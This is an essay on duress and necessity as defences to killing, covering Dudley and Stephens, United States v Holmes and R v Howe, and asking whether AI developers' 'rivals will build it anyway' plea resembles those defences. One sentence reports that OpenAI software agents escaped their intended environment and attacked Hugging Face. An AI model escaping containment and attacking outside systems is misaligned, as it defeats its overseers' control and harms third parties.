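# Duress and necessity as defences to killing, and whether the legal bar on them reaches extinction risk

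## What are duress and necessity, and why would an AI developer plead them?

Duress and necessity are criminal-law defences for people who break the law under extreme pressure. A defendant who pleads duress admits the act but says that a threat of death or serious injury left no real choice. Necessity is the claim that breaking the law was the only way to avoid a greater evil. English courts, and many others in the common-law world, accept these defences for many crimes but bar them for murder. English judges set this bar for necessity in *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), where shipwrecked sailors had killed a cabin boy for food, and for duress in *R v Howe* (1987).

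Several leaders of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence now make a similar plea. They say that the technology could cause catastrophe, even human extinction, but that they must keep building it because rivals will build it regardless. They are answering critics, not a court, but their argument has the structure of a legal defence because they acknowledge a grave danger to others and claim to have no real alternative to causing it.

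### The plea as developers put it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, put the argument plainly in January 2026. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He made the same argument about countries. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He thought the idea of stopping, or even slowing substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". The most he thought possible was to deny autocracies advanced chips and use the resulting lead, a few years at best, to build more carefully.

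By September Amodei wanted to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had escaped their intended environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called building the technology too fast "reckless" and proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second, which includes limits on the rate of progress, needs coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third needs agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk quickly agreed that the industry should slow down. But Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, found it hard to imagine companies holding back while unsure that their competitors would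 too. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, read Amodei's reliance on coordination as acknowledging that safety concerns conflict with commercial and geopolitical competition.

Governments make the plea too. That same month, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (reported in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

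The November 2026 version is more mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible, and said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Part of this argument is that stopping would achieve nothing, but the rest is that going on is better, which is different from having no choice. Anthropic also implied that it had a choice when it called its position "a calculated bet", in a statement quoted by Lawfare, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the front.

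The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, is unpersuaded by the argument that "if we don't do it, then someone else will". He lists it as one of four likely explanations for the AI race, along with market incentives, overconfidence, and each company's belief that humanity needs that company to get there first, but he stresses that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. He compares this reasoning, when combined with market incentives, to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He also thinks the appeal to China overlooks the fairly obvious point that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world.

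A comment on *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, offers a better argument for the developers. Suppose a laboratory believes that its project carries a 10% risk of extinction. Whether it should continue depends on what would happen if it stopped. Success might bring lasting safety and end such gambles, while withdrawal might only leave another laboratory to take the same gamble. The commenter still does not conclude that racing is right, and favours work towards a global pause. The commenter also points out that many versions of the argument simply assume that coordination is infeasible. The plea depends mostly on that assumption, and the developers who make the plea are among those whose conduct decides whether the assumption is true.

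### How large a risk?

The newest estimates come mostly from researchers who work at AI labs or have ties to them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Curi and colleagues. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects these estimates and adds a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

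Estimates from the heads of laboratories are older and less precisely defined. Amodei's range of 10–25% dates from 2023 and covers more than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives his wording as "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Musk at 10–30% and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun below 0.01%, with the warning that people mean different things by "doom". In his November essay, Amodei argued that the odds depend on how people build AI, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make the risks very small.

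Typical answers in surveys are lower. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. The organisers of that event, held at Harvard University, asked their audience an adapted version of the question beforehand. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the organisers attribute the difference partly to the kind of person who attends such an event.

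*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question as the 2023 survey. It still used that survey as the human comparison, though the survey is now rather old for such a fast-moving field. The models' answer of 10% adds little evidence about the danger, since they learned from what people had written.

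"Extinction or disempowerment" is also an awkward category for a lawyer, because homicide requires a death. If humanity permanently lost control of its future but went on living, that would be an enormous wrong but not a homicide.

### Murder, manslaughter and states of mind

English law has two general homicide offences. Murder is an unlawful killing with the intention to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, meaning really serious injury, according to *Homicide law* (2025), a call for evidence from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A person who intends only to injure someone seriously, but kills them, is therefore guilty of murder, and the judge must impose a life sentence.

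Manslaughter is unlawful killing that is less serious than murder, and the judge may choose a lower sentence. It includes killing by gross negligence, by a dangerous criminal act, or by conduct the defendant knew carried a risk of death or serious harm. It also includes killings that would be murder but for a partial defence, such as loss of control.

The two offences differ mainly in the defendant's state of mind. Intention usually has its ordinary meaning, so a man who decides to kill someone and shoots them intends the death. A jury may also, but need not, find intention where the defendant did not aim to kill but death was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention. The Law Commission gives the example of someone who pushes another person off a high cliff without meaning to kill them.

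Recklessness is knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. Negligence is failing to act as a reasonably careful person would, whether or not the person noticed the risk. A lorry driver is reckless if he sets off knowing that the brakes are failing, and negligent if he never thinks to check them. Negligence becomes gross, and so can be manslaughter, when there was an obvious risk of death and the jury judges the conduct bad enough to be criminal.

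A developer who publicly estimates a 10% chance of killing everyone is aware of the risk, but neither aims at the deaths nor foresees them as virtually certain. Recklessness seems the nearest description, provided that the risk is an unreasonable one to take. A developer who makes the racing plea denies that it is unreasonable.

Defences, too, are divided into justifications and excuses. A defendant who pleads a justification claims that the act was right, or at least permitted, in the circumstances, while one who pleads an excuse accepts that the act was wrong but claims that they should not be blamed for it. Lawyers commonly treat necessity as a justification and duress as an excuse, though the classification is disputed and the Law Commission does not engage with the dispute.

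Whether an act is justified or merely excused affects how other people should respond to it. Bystanders may help with a justified act, but they have good reason to prevent an excused one if they can. Amodei writes that a company run as Anthropic means to be could lower the overall risk from AI, compared with a world without it. That is a justification, and if he is right, governments should want Anthropic to succeed. Curi and colleagues reported on executives who see a race they cannot safely slow on their own and who urge governments to restrain the whole field. Their position sounds closer to an excuse, and it implies that someone should stop them along with their competitors.

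### The elements of the three defences

Each of these is a full defence, so a defendant who succeeds is acquitted. English courts apply the same general principles to both forms of duress. The conditions are strict, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, restated them in *R v Z* (2005).

Duress by threats is a defence for someone who commits a crime because another person threatens death or serious injury:

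- Someone orders the defendant to commit a crime, and threatens to kill or seriously injure the defendant or another person otherwise.
- The defendant reasonably believes that the harm will follow a refusal immediately or almost immediately.
- A person of ordinary firmness might have given in as well.
- The defendant has no reasonable way out, such as going to the police.
- The defendant did not court the threat, for instance by joining a violent gang.

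A shop manager who hands over the day's takings because a robber is holding a knife to a colleague's throat has the defence of duress if charged with helping with the theft.

Duress of circumstances is the same defence where the danger comes from the situation and nobody demands the crime:

- The defendant reasonably believes that someone will die or suffer serious injury unless the defendant commits the crime.
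- The conditions about immediacy, ordinary firmness, escape and fault apply as before.

The Law Commission illustrates it with a driver at a traffic light who speeds away dangerously when a person with a gun approaches the car. The driver may plead duress to a charge of dangerous driving, even though the gunman never demanded it.

Necessity is the plea that breaking the law was the only way to avoid a greater evil:

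- The defendant faces a choice between evils, with no lawful way of avoiding both.
- The defendant does no more than the emergency requires.
- The harm done is smaller than the harm avoided.

Someone who tears down a neighbour's fence to stop a fire spreading along the street could plead necessity. The defence rests on comparing the harm done with the harm avoided, so it can apply even when nobody's life is in danger and the person is calm. English courts have never defined its limits very clearly, and the Law Commission left it out of its 2006 review of murder because it concerns many other crimes as well.

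### Does competition count?

Competitive pressure on an AI developer usually does not meet the requirements of these defences. Losing customers, investors or a national lead in technology is not death or serious injury, even if it ruins the company. The harm is also not immediate in the sense that courts require, since a race between companies or states runs over months and years.

Developers also have ways out of the race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 rather than contribute to it, and OpenAI paused part of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's undertaking to stop if safety came to look impossible is creditable, but it is hard to reconcile with a plea of compulsion, because a person with no choice could not give it. He also recalls that, well before Anthropic existed, he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the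 field at all". The founders of these companies entered the race knowingly. This differs from joining a violent gang, but a court would probably ask why they should benefit from a pressure they had helped to create.

Necessity suits the developers better because it doesn't require a threat of death. *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues mostly against ever accepting a risk of extinction, but it allows two exceptions, both of them lesser-evil arguments. AI might reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war, enough to lower the total risk of extinction, or the alternative might be worse than extinction, such as a permanent global tyranny. A developer would need good evidence for either claim. The developer would also have to show that no lawful third option was open, and the coordinated slowdown that Amodei himself proposes is an obvious candidate.

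But the conditions could hold in a hypothetical case. A laboratory knows that a careless rival is days from switching on a system that will very probably kill everyone. No government will act in time, and the laboratory can stop the rival only by switching on its own system first, which is safer but still carries a 5% chance of killing everyone. The developers, like everyone else, face an immediate threat of death, and they have no lawful escape. These facts would make a strong defence to a charge of theft or dangerous driving, but no defence to a charge of murder in England. The open question is whether that bar also applies to people who do not intend to kill anyone but knowingly accept a small chance of killing everyone.

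The law can bear on that in two ways. First, it might actually apply. If an AI system killed thousands of people, prosecutors could consider homicide charges against its makers, who could plead that competition had forced them to act as they did. After an extinction there would be no prosecutor, court or defendant, so criminal law could matter only beforehand, through offences that do not require a death.

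The law's other use is as a source of moral reasoning. Judges and their critics have argued since 1884 about what desperate people may do to the innocent, often with real defendants in front of them. Some of their reasons may apply to an AI laboratory as well as to a lifeboat, but others plainly will not. In 2006, for example, the Law Commission wanted to let people accused of murder plead duress but make them prove it, partly because a claim of duress is easy to invent and hard to disprove. That is a sensible concern about trials, but it has no bearing on whether a person whose claim is true has done wrong.

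## What did Dudley and Stephens decide, and for what reasons?

*The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* set the bar on necessity as a defence to murder. When they came ashore, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens freely described what they had done, and a jury accepted almost every fact that a plea of necessity requires. Lord Coleridge, speaking for a unanimous court of five judges, still held that they were guilty of murder.

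### The killing of Richard Parker

Dudley was captain of the *Mignonette*, a 52-foot yacht he had agreed to sail from Southampton to its new owner in Australia. He left in May 1884 with Stephens, another seaman, Edmund Brooks, and a seventeen-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker. On 5 July a storm sank the yacht 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. The four escaped in an open boat with two tins of turnips and no water. On the fourth day they caught a small turtle, which they finished on the twelfth. For the next eight days they ate nothing. Their only fresh water was the rain they caught in their oilskin capes, and from 13 July they also drank their own urine.

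On the eighteenth day Dudley and Stephens suggested to Brooks that someone should die to save the rest, and Brooks disagreed. On 24 July Dudley proposed drawing lots, and Brooks refused again. Nobody asked Parker, who was helpless in the bottom of the boat, weak from hunger and drinking seawater. The next day, with still no ship in sight, Dudley said a prayer for forgiveness, told the boy that his time had come, and put a knife into his throat. Stephens had agreed to the killing and Brooks had not, but all three men lived on the body until a passing ship picked them up four days later.

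The jury at Exeter did not find the men guilty or not guilty. It returned a special verdict, which sets out the facts and leaves the judges to say what crime, if any, they amount to. Coleridge read out the findings, of which these mattered most:

- If the men had not eaten the boy, they would probably have died within the four days before the rescue.
- The boy was much weaker and was likely to have died before them.
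- There was no sail in sight, nor any reasonable prospect of relief.
- There was no appreciable chance of saving life except by killing someone for the others to eat.
- If it was necessary to kill anybody, there was no greater necessity for killing the boy than for killing one of the three men.

All but the last of these helped the defence. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

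Much of the public had sided with Dudley and Stephens. Parker's eldest brother forgave Dudley in open court and shook his hand (Cohan 2006, *Homicide by Necessity*). According to the bookseller Wildy's summary of *Cannibalism and the Common Law*, a 1984 book by the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson, the legal authorities were so determined to establish that necessity was no defence to murder that they manipulated procedure to get their ruling. Simpson thought the commutation showed great public and legal ambivalence about the killing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's review.

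### Coleridge's reasons

Coleridge spent much of the judgment looking for authority in earlier decisions and the work of respected legal writers. The defence argued that old definitions of murder left room for killing an innocent person to save one's own life. Coleridge went through the same writers and concluded that they nearly always used "necessity" to mean self-defence. He relied most on Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge. Hale allowed a man to kill his attacker, but wrote that someone whose attacker orders him to kill a bystander "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent". Hale also thought that a starving man who steals food is a thief, and Coleridge inferred that he would not have excused murder on the same ground.

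The best authority for a defence of necessity was the lawyer and philosopher Francis Bacon, who had written that a shipwrecked man may push another off a floating plank to save himself. Coleridge replied that Bacon cited no authority for this. He accepted that Bacon might be right in some conceivable circumstances, but said that a general permission to kill an innocent neighbour "certainly is not law at the present day". He could find no decided English case that supported the defence. The closest was a story of seven Englishmen adrift in the Caribbean in about 1641, which had reached him through a medical treatise published in Amsterdam.

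This shows that the defence had little support, but not that English law had already rejected it. Some of the old writers had left the example of the plank undecided, and commissioners who had recently drafted a criminal code had deliberately left the question to the courts. The judgment therefore depends heavily on Coleridge's other reasons, which are moral and practical.

Lord Coleridge denied that anyone has an absolute need to stay alive, and said that the plainest duty is sometimes to die. His examples were soldiers in war, a captain's duty to his crew, a crew's duty to its passengers, and the *Birkenhead*, a sinking troopship whose soldiers stood back while the women and children took to the boats. He added that people in a Christian country already had the example of Christ.

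Coleridge next asked who was to judge the necessity. If the defence existed, the man who stood to gain from the killing would decide whether it was necessary. Coleridge also saw no measure for comparing the value of lives: "Is it to be strength, or intellect, or what?" Dudley and Stephens had chosen "the weakest, the youngest, the most unresisting", and the jury had found no greater necessity for killing the boy than for killing one of the men.

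Coleridge feared that later defendants could use the principle as a "legal cloak for unbridled passion and atrocious crime", though he did not call this particular killing devilish. Mr Justice Grove, who sat with him, argued that if the men were justified in killing Parker, two of the three survivors could next have justifiably killed the third, and the stronger of those two could then have killed the weaker. The law might therefore allow three people to be killed to give a fourth a chance of rescue.

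Finally, Coleridge accepted that the temptation had been terrible and that judges might have given way to it too. "We are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves," he said. But he held that a man had no right to call temptation an excuse because he might have yielded to it himself, and that pity for the criminal must not change the definition of the crime. He left it to the Crown to show mercy if the law was too hard on the two men.

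### An American lifeboat

An American court had dealt with a similar case forty-two years earlier and left more room for the defence. In April 1841 the *William Brown*, sailing from Liverpool to Philadelphia, hit an iceberg and sank with thirty-one passengers still aboard. Another thirty-two passengers and nine of the crew were in the long-boat, which leaked and held about twice as many people as it could safely carry. The following night, in heavy rain and rough water, the crew began throwing passengers overboard. The Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)* gives the number killed as sixteen, none of them sailors. The crew's only rule was to spare women and not to part husbands from wives. They consulted nobody and drew no lots. Cohan adds that they threw out two men the next morning, when the boat was no longer overloaded. A ship rescued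 everyone else that day.

Prosecutors charged one seaman, Alexander Holmes, the only crew member they could find in Philadelphia. A grand jury had refused to indict him for murder, so the charge was manslaughter. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), Justice Henry Baldwin told the trial jury that necessity can make a killing lawful. He said that if two people who owe each other no special duty end up, by accident, where only one can live, neither has to give way, and neither commits a crime by fighting for the only means of safety. But the danger must be instant and overwhelming, and the killer must have no obligation to put the other person's safety first.

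Holmes did not meet that last condition. Baldwin said that sailors accept the dangers of the sea as part of their work and still owe a duty to their passengers after the ship goes down. The boat had to keep enough sailors to manage it, or everyone would drown, but any sailors beyond that number had no right to save themselves by sacrificing a passenger.

Baldwin wanted people of equal standing to use a fair procedure whenever there was time for one. If those on board could see the disaster coming, they should consult one another and draw lots, and the others could use force if the loser resisted. Only a danger too sudden for consultation would excuse them from drawing lots. He knew of no method "so consonant both to humanity and to justice", and he considered it in some sense an appeal to God. He also described the situation that the *Mignonette*'s crew would later face, with a boat in no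 danger of sinking and no food left, and said that all the writers prescribed lots in that case.

The jury took about sixteen hours to convict Holmes and recommended mercy. Baldwin sentenced him to a $20 fine and six months in prison, the same term that Dudley and Stephens eventually received.

Baldwin's remarks about lots were not strictly needed for the conviction, since Holmes was a sailor and had breached his duty by throwing out passengers. Later courts may follow such remarks, which lawyers call *obiter dicta*, but they don't have to, and Coleridge did not. He thought the Americans had reached the right result on the "somewhat strange ground" that the people in the boat should have voted on the victim by ballot. Baldwin had proposed a fair lottery, which gives everyone the same chance, rather than a vote, in which the majority can pick on whomever it likes. Coleridge seems to have known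 the case from a textbook, which may explain the mistake, but he still dismissed the argument for lots without really answering it.

### The custom of the sea

Baldwin's rule was close to what seamen believed. Under what they called the custom of the sea, starving castaways could kill and eat one of their number if they chose the person by lot. Cohan collects many cases. The survivors of the *Essex*, an American whaler sunk by a whale in 1820, drew lots in their boats. In 1874 castaways from the *Euxine*, a British coal ship, drew lots, and the lot fell on an Italian sailor. The authorities in Singapore began proceedings against the others but released them. Simpson found that when Dudley landed at Falmouth, local people objected less to his killing the boy than to his failure to draw lots first. So it is not surprising that Dudley told the customs officers everything and was astonished when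 the police arrested him.

The practice was often much crueller than the rule. According to Harvard Magazine's *The 1884 Cannibalism-at-Sea Case That Still Has Harvard Talking*, the victims were almost always cabin boys, racial or national minorities, or others of low social standing. In 1765 the crew of the *Peggy* told their captain that they had drawn lots and that an enslaved African on board had lost. Cohan also reports a suspicion that survivors rigged most of these lotteries, or made them up afterwards to hide the murder of someone they disliked.

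Campàs Velasco (2025), in *Navigating maritime law, law of the sea and human rights protection*, uses this history to defend the prosecution of Dudley and Stephens. Some historians see the prosecution as an imposition by London lawyers on the customs of working seamen. Campàs Velasco replies that ships had their own hierarchies, and that crews sometimes drew lots only among the cabin boys because the men had families to support. On the *Francis Spaight* in 1835, though, some of the boys were supporting widowed mothers. On this view, the criminal law protected the right to life of people whom stronger shipmates would otherwise have sacrificed. The argument supports Coleridge's fear about leaving the decision to those who benefit from it, but it is a weaker objection to a fair lottery that includes everyone.

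The American judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected even that. "There is no rule of human jettison," he wrote in 1931, in a passage on the *Holmes* case that Cohan quotes. Jettison means throwing cargo overboard to save a ship. Campàs Velasco prefers an ancient maritime rule called general average as a model of shared sacrifice. It requires the owners of whatever survives to help pay for the lost cargo, but no payment can compensate a drowned passenger.

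Cardozo thought some people would volunteer to jump, and that if too few did, the rest must take their chance together, partly because nobody can know when a sail may appear out of the fog. In *Holmes* a ship appeared the next day, and everyone might have lived if the crew had waited. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust people who say that a killing is their only hope. It applies less to Dudley and Stephens, since the jury found that they would otherwise probably have died before help came.

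### Would a fair lottery have changed the result?

One can read Coleridge as condemning only the choice of Parker. He stressed the boy's weakness, quoted the finding that killing him was no more necessary than killing anyone else, and conceded that Bacon's plank example might be right in some circumstances. In that example nobody selects a victim, because there are only two people and one place. Dudley and Stephens had not drawn lots, so the court did not have to decide what difference a lottery would have made.

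The wider reading fits the judgment better. Coleridge asked whether a person may kill an innocent person to save their own life, and answered no. He knew that the court in *Holmes* favoured some fair way of choosing the victim, and he refused to follow that decision. Cohan concludes that the killing would have been murder even if the men had chosen fairly, which goes a little beyond what Coleridge said but is probably what he would have held. Later lawyers have generally read the rule this broadly. CLIC's *Necessity*, a guide to Hong Kong law, states flatly that necessity cannot be a defence to murder, with a narrow exception that some see in *Re A*, a 2001 case about conjoined twins.

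Consent would not have made a lottery lawful, because English law does not let a person authorise their own killing. An agreement to draw lots would help only if necessity were already a defence. It is also hard to say who would have to agree. Brooks refused twice, and Parker was too ill to be asked. Cohan wonders whether the others could draw a lot for someone who objected, and whether that person could then lawfully kill in self-defence. Baldwin allowed force against a loser who resists, but he did not say what should happen to someone who had never agreed to take part.

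A fair lottery would meet some of Coleridge's objections, whether or not the law would have accepted it. Nobody has to compare the value of lives, because the draw doesn't depend on strength or intellect, and the weakest person is in no more danger than the captain. But the people drawing lots must first decide that somebody has to die, and a lottery doesn't settle who may make that decision. Immanuel Kant also held that nobody may use a human being merely as a means to other people's ends. By that standard, as Cohan presents it, the winners still treat the loser as a thing, however fairly they chose him.

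### How well do the reasons stand up?

Critics have found the examples of noble death unconvincing. Cohan points out that soldiers who die in battle die for some benefit to others, while four men who starved together would have saved nobody. But Coleridge was arguing only that self-preservation does not override every duty, and his examples do show that. One of them, a captain's duty to his crew, also fits the facts, because Dudley was Parker's captain. If Baldwin was right about sailors and passengers, that duty might have been enough to convict Dudley without any general bar on necessity, though Stephens would have been a harder case.

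Coleridge asked who is to judge the necessity, and the fairly obvious answer is a jury, after the event. Baldwin gave that answer in *Holmes*, where he said that nobody may judge their own conduct when other people's lives are at stake, so the accused must satisfy the court that the necessity was real. Juries do much the same when a defendant pleads self-defence, and the jury at Exeter made detailed findings about the need to kill. Coleridge's objection is stronger if it is about evidence. The witnesses to a killing in a lifeboat are the survivors, and the person with most reason to contradict them is dead. Dudley was remarkably candid, but then he didn't think he had committed a crime. A later castaway who knew that necessity would lead to an acquittal would have a strong reason to exaggerate it.

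The judgment is weakest on whether the killing did any good. Coleridge said that a ship might have come the next day or might never have come, and that either way the boy's death would have been "unnecessary and profitless". Cohan finds this puzzling given the verdict, and it does leave out what happened. The men were rescued on the fourth day after the killing, and they probably would not have lived that long without the food. Still, they could not have known on 25 July that a ship would come in time. As Coleridge put it earlier in the judgment, they killed "upon the chance of preserving their own lives".

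The jury thought Parker was likely to die before the others, which raises the question of why the men did not wait. Cohan takes Coleridge to have expected them to wait and then eat the body, although Coleridge never quite says so. The jury found that the men thought they would very probably starve unless they ate at once or very soon. The men were also desperate for something to drink, and they collected the boy's blood in a bailer.

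Cohan also thinks the court was wrong to fear that the defence would become a cloak for crime. Dudley and Stephens were not habitual criminals, and they had discussed the killing, put it off and gone ahead only when starvation seemed close. The court could have accepted the defence in principle and rejected it on the facts, because Dudley had apparently declined to replace rotten beams before the voyage and so had helped to cause the danger. That would have convicted Dudley and left the defence open to others. But Coleridge was worried about how later defendants would use it, and the history of rigged lotteries suggests he had some reason to be.

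Grove's sequence of killings is a better argument than it first looks, though it isn't decisive. If no ship came, the choice would be between one survivor and none, so a defender of necessity could accept even the last killing. But such killings are usually defended because one death saves several people, and by the last round one man would be killing another to save only himself.

### A justification, an excuse, or both?

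Coleridge did not keep justification and excuse apart. He asked whether any "well-recognised excuse" could justify the killing, and he ended by ruling that the facts were no legal justification and that temptation was no excuse. He denied both, but his arguments mostly concern justification. His points about the value of lives, the choice of the weakest and the right to decide who dies are all reasons to think that the men acted wrongly, which a defendant who asks only for an excuse already admits.

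Coleridge argued against an excuse because he feared it would be abused, and he remarked that judges might themselves fail to meet the standards they set. A standard can be right even if most people would break it under enough pressure, but that doesn't explain why the law should punish someone for breaking it when nearly anyone would. According to Cohan, Kant held that pushing a man off the plank is wrong but unpunishable, since the threat of a later execution cannot outweigh the certainty of drowning now. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. had written in 1881, three years before the *Mignonette* sank, that the law would not punish even a deliberate killing if it was the only way to save one's own life. After Coleridge's judgment, according to Harvard Magazine, American judges became less willing to accept the plea.

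A defender of Coleridge can reply that a conviction not only deters but also records that Parker had as much right to live as the men who ate him, and that an acquittal, even on the ground of excuse, might have obscured this. The Crown could then adjust the punishment to suit the two men. This division of labour is reasonable, but it left Dudley and Stephens under sentence of death until a minister chose to spare them. A court free to treat their suffering as a partial excuse might have given them roughly the same six months, but they received that sentence as a favour and remained convicted murderers.

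## Why is duress no defence to murder in English law?

In a case of duress by threats, unlike Dudley's killing of the cabin boy, someone else orders the defendant to kill, and it seems natural to blame that person instead. For twelve years the House of Lords allowed some people accused of murder to plead duress. It withdrew the defence from all of them in 1987, and from people accused of attempted murder in 1992, by three votes to two.

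### From Lynch to Howe

The judges had little authority to rely on. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* appeared in the 1760s, repeated Hale's maxim that a man should die rather than kill an innocent. Blackstone thought society could excuse acts that were crimes only under its own laws, but not crimes against the law of God. Few defendants tested this. Sir James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge and historian of criminal law whom the House of Lords quoted in *R v Gotts* (1992), wrote in 1883 that in nearly thirty years he had never known anyone plead compulsion except married women, who had a special defence of obeying their husbands. He found two reported cases about threats, neither of which involved murder. In one, rebels had forced a man into their army in 1745, and in the other, rioters had forced people to help break threshing machines.

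In *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (1975), the House of Lords held by three to two that an accomplice to murder could plead duress. Members of the IRA, an Irish republican paramilitary group, had made Lynch drive them to a place where they shot a policeman, and then drive them away. He said he was certain they would kill him if he refused. The trial judge would not let the jury consider duress, and the appeal court in Belfast agreed with him by two to one. According to a 2006 consultation paper from Ireland's Law Reform Commission, Lord Wilberforce reasoned that murder may be the most heinous of crimes, but someone who helps a killer can be less to blame than the killer, so an accomplice might plead duress even if the killer never could. Lord Simon dissented, asking why the law should not draw the line between murder and lesser crimes if it had to draw an arbitrary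 line somewhere.

The defendant in *Abbott v The Queen* (1977) took a much more direct part in the killing. He held a woman while someone else stabbed her, and said he had acted under threats. The Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, ruled by a majority that a person who takes part in the killing itself cannot plead duress. Lord Salmon said that judges had no power to invent a new defence to murder. Lord Wilberforce, now in the minority, complained that the majority never explained why denying the defence to every actual killer made for "sounder law and better ethics".

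After *Abbott*, whether a defendant could plead duress to murder depended on his physical part in the crime, which is a poor guide to blame. An accomplice who supplies the gun and chooses the place can be as guilty as the person who fires it. In *R v Howe* (1987), Howe, aged nineteen, and Bannister, aged twenty, took orders from a thirty-five-year-old called Murray. According to *R v Howe & Bannister*, a summary of the case, they joined in beating a seventeen-year-old, whom another of the group then strangled. The following night they strangled a second young man themselves, on Murray's orders. Murray had told them that they would suffer the same treatment if they disobeyed. Under the earlier decisions they could plead duress for the first death, where they had only helped, but not for the second.

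All five judges agreed that this distinction could not stand. They overruled *Lynch* and took the defence away from accomplices instead of extending it to killers.

### The Lords' reasons

The speeches in *Howe* overlap a good deal, but they contain five main reasons:

- **The value of an innocent life.** Lord Hailsham, who as Lord Chancellor was the senior judge, said a reasonable person might reflect that an innocent life is worth at least as much as their own or a loved one's. Someone who kills under threat therefore cannot claim to have chosen the lesser evil. Lord Griffiths appealed to the special sanctity of human life, and Lord Mackay found it repugnant that the law should let anyone choose which of two innocent people is to die.
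- **Fortitude.** Hailsham thought that the criminal law should set a standard of conduct, and that ordinary people are capable of meeting it even at the cost of their lives.
- **Terrorists and gangs.** Griffiths pointed to a "rising tide of violence and terrorism" and thought it a bad time to relax the law.
- **Mercy elsewhere.** Hailsham relied on officials to soften the rule. Prosecutors need not bring every case, and the Home Secretary and the Parole Board can release a prisoner early.
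- **Parliament.** Lords Bridge, Brandon and Mackay held that any change on so controversial a subject should come from legislation.

Hailsham also tied duress to *Dudley and Stephens*. He said duress is only the kind of necessity that wrongful threats cause, and he could not see why a person of ordinary fortitude should be excused for giving way to threats but not to other pressures. On that reasoning, Howe could not rely on Murray's threats as a defence to murder, because Dudley had not been allowed to rely on hunger.

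The comparison is fair about the pressure, since a starving man and a man with a gun at his head are probably about equally desperate. But the cases differ in two other ways. Dudley chose his victim, and much of Coleridge's criticism of him concerned that choice, whereas a person under duress usually has no say in who the victim is. A court that acquits a coerced killer can still convict whoever made the threat, while in a lifeboat there is nobody else to convict. Both differences make duress easier to excuse than necessity, and Hailsham did not really answer them by saying that the pressure on the will is the same. If he was right, though, an AI developer gains nothing by describing competition as duress rather than necessity.

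### The parent and the hero

Hailsham's comparison of lives is a good answer to someone who claims to have done right, because one innocent person has died in place of another and only the survivor is better off. But most people who plead duress are asking for an excuse, and they can agree that the victim's life was worth as much as their own. The English Law Commission stressed this in 1993, when it examined the arguments in *Howe* one by one and rejected them.

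The comparison is also hard to apply to a parent. If a gunman threatens to kill a woman's son unless she shoots a stranger, she cannot satisfy Hale's maxim by dying herself. English courts accept threats against other people as duress. Lord Lowry raised such threats when he sat on Lynch's appeal in Belfast, and again in *Gotts*, where he said that they fundamentally alter the moral problem. Refusing to kill is brave when you will die for it, but it looks less like courage when your child will die instead, and might even be a failure of duty.

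Hailsham had considered this, since he mentioned the life of a loved one as well as the defendant's own. The stranger may be somebody's child too, and the two lives are equal even if one is dearer to the mother. That seems right, and it shows that she would not be justified in shooting, but not that she deserves a conviction for murder. Hailsham's argument also depends on how many lives are threatened. If the gunman threatens her three children, a comparison of lives no longer favours the stranger, and Hailsham has to rely on his other claim, that the end does not justify the means.

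Many critics have said that the bar demands heroism. Hailsham came close to admitting this by refusing to suppose that an ordinary person of reasonable fortitude is incapable of heroism when the alternative is taking an innocent life. The Law Commission replied in 1993, in a passage that the Law Reform Commission quotes, that for the criminal law to demand heroic behaviour is "not only futile, but also wrong". People deserve credit for heroism, but the state should not punish those who fail to show it.

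Duress already fails as a defence unless a person of ordinary firmness might have given in, so cowards would be convicted even without the bar on pleading it to murder. The bar affects only defendants who were as brave as could reasonably be expected and met every other condition of the defence.

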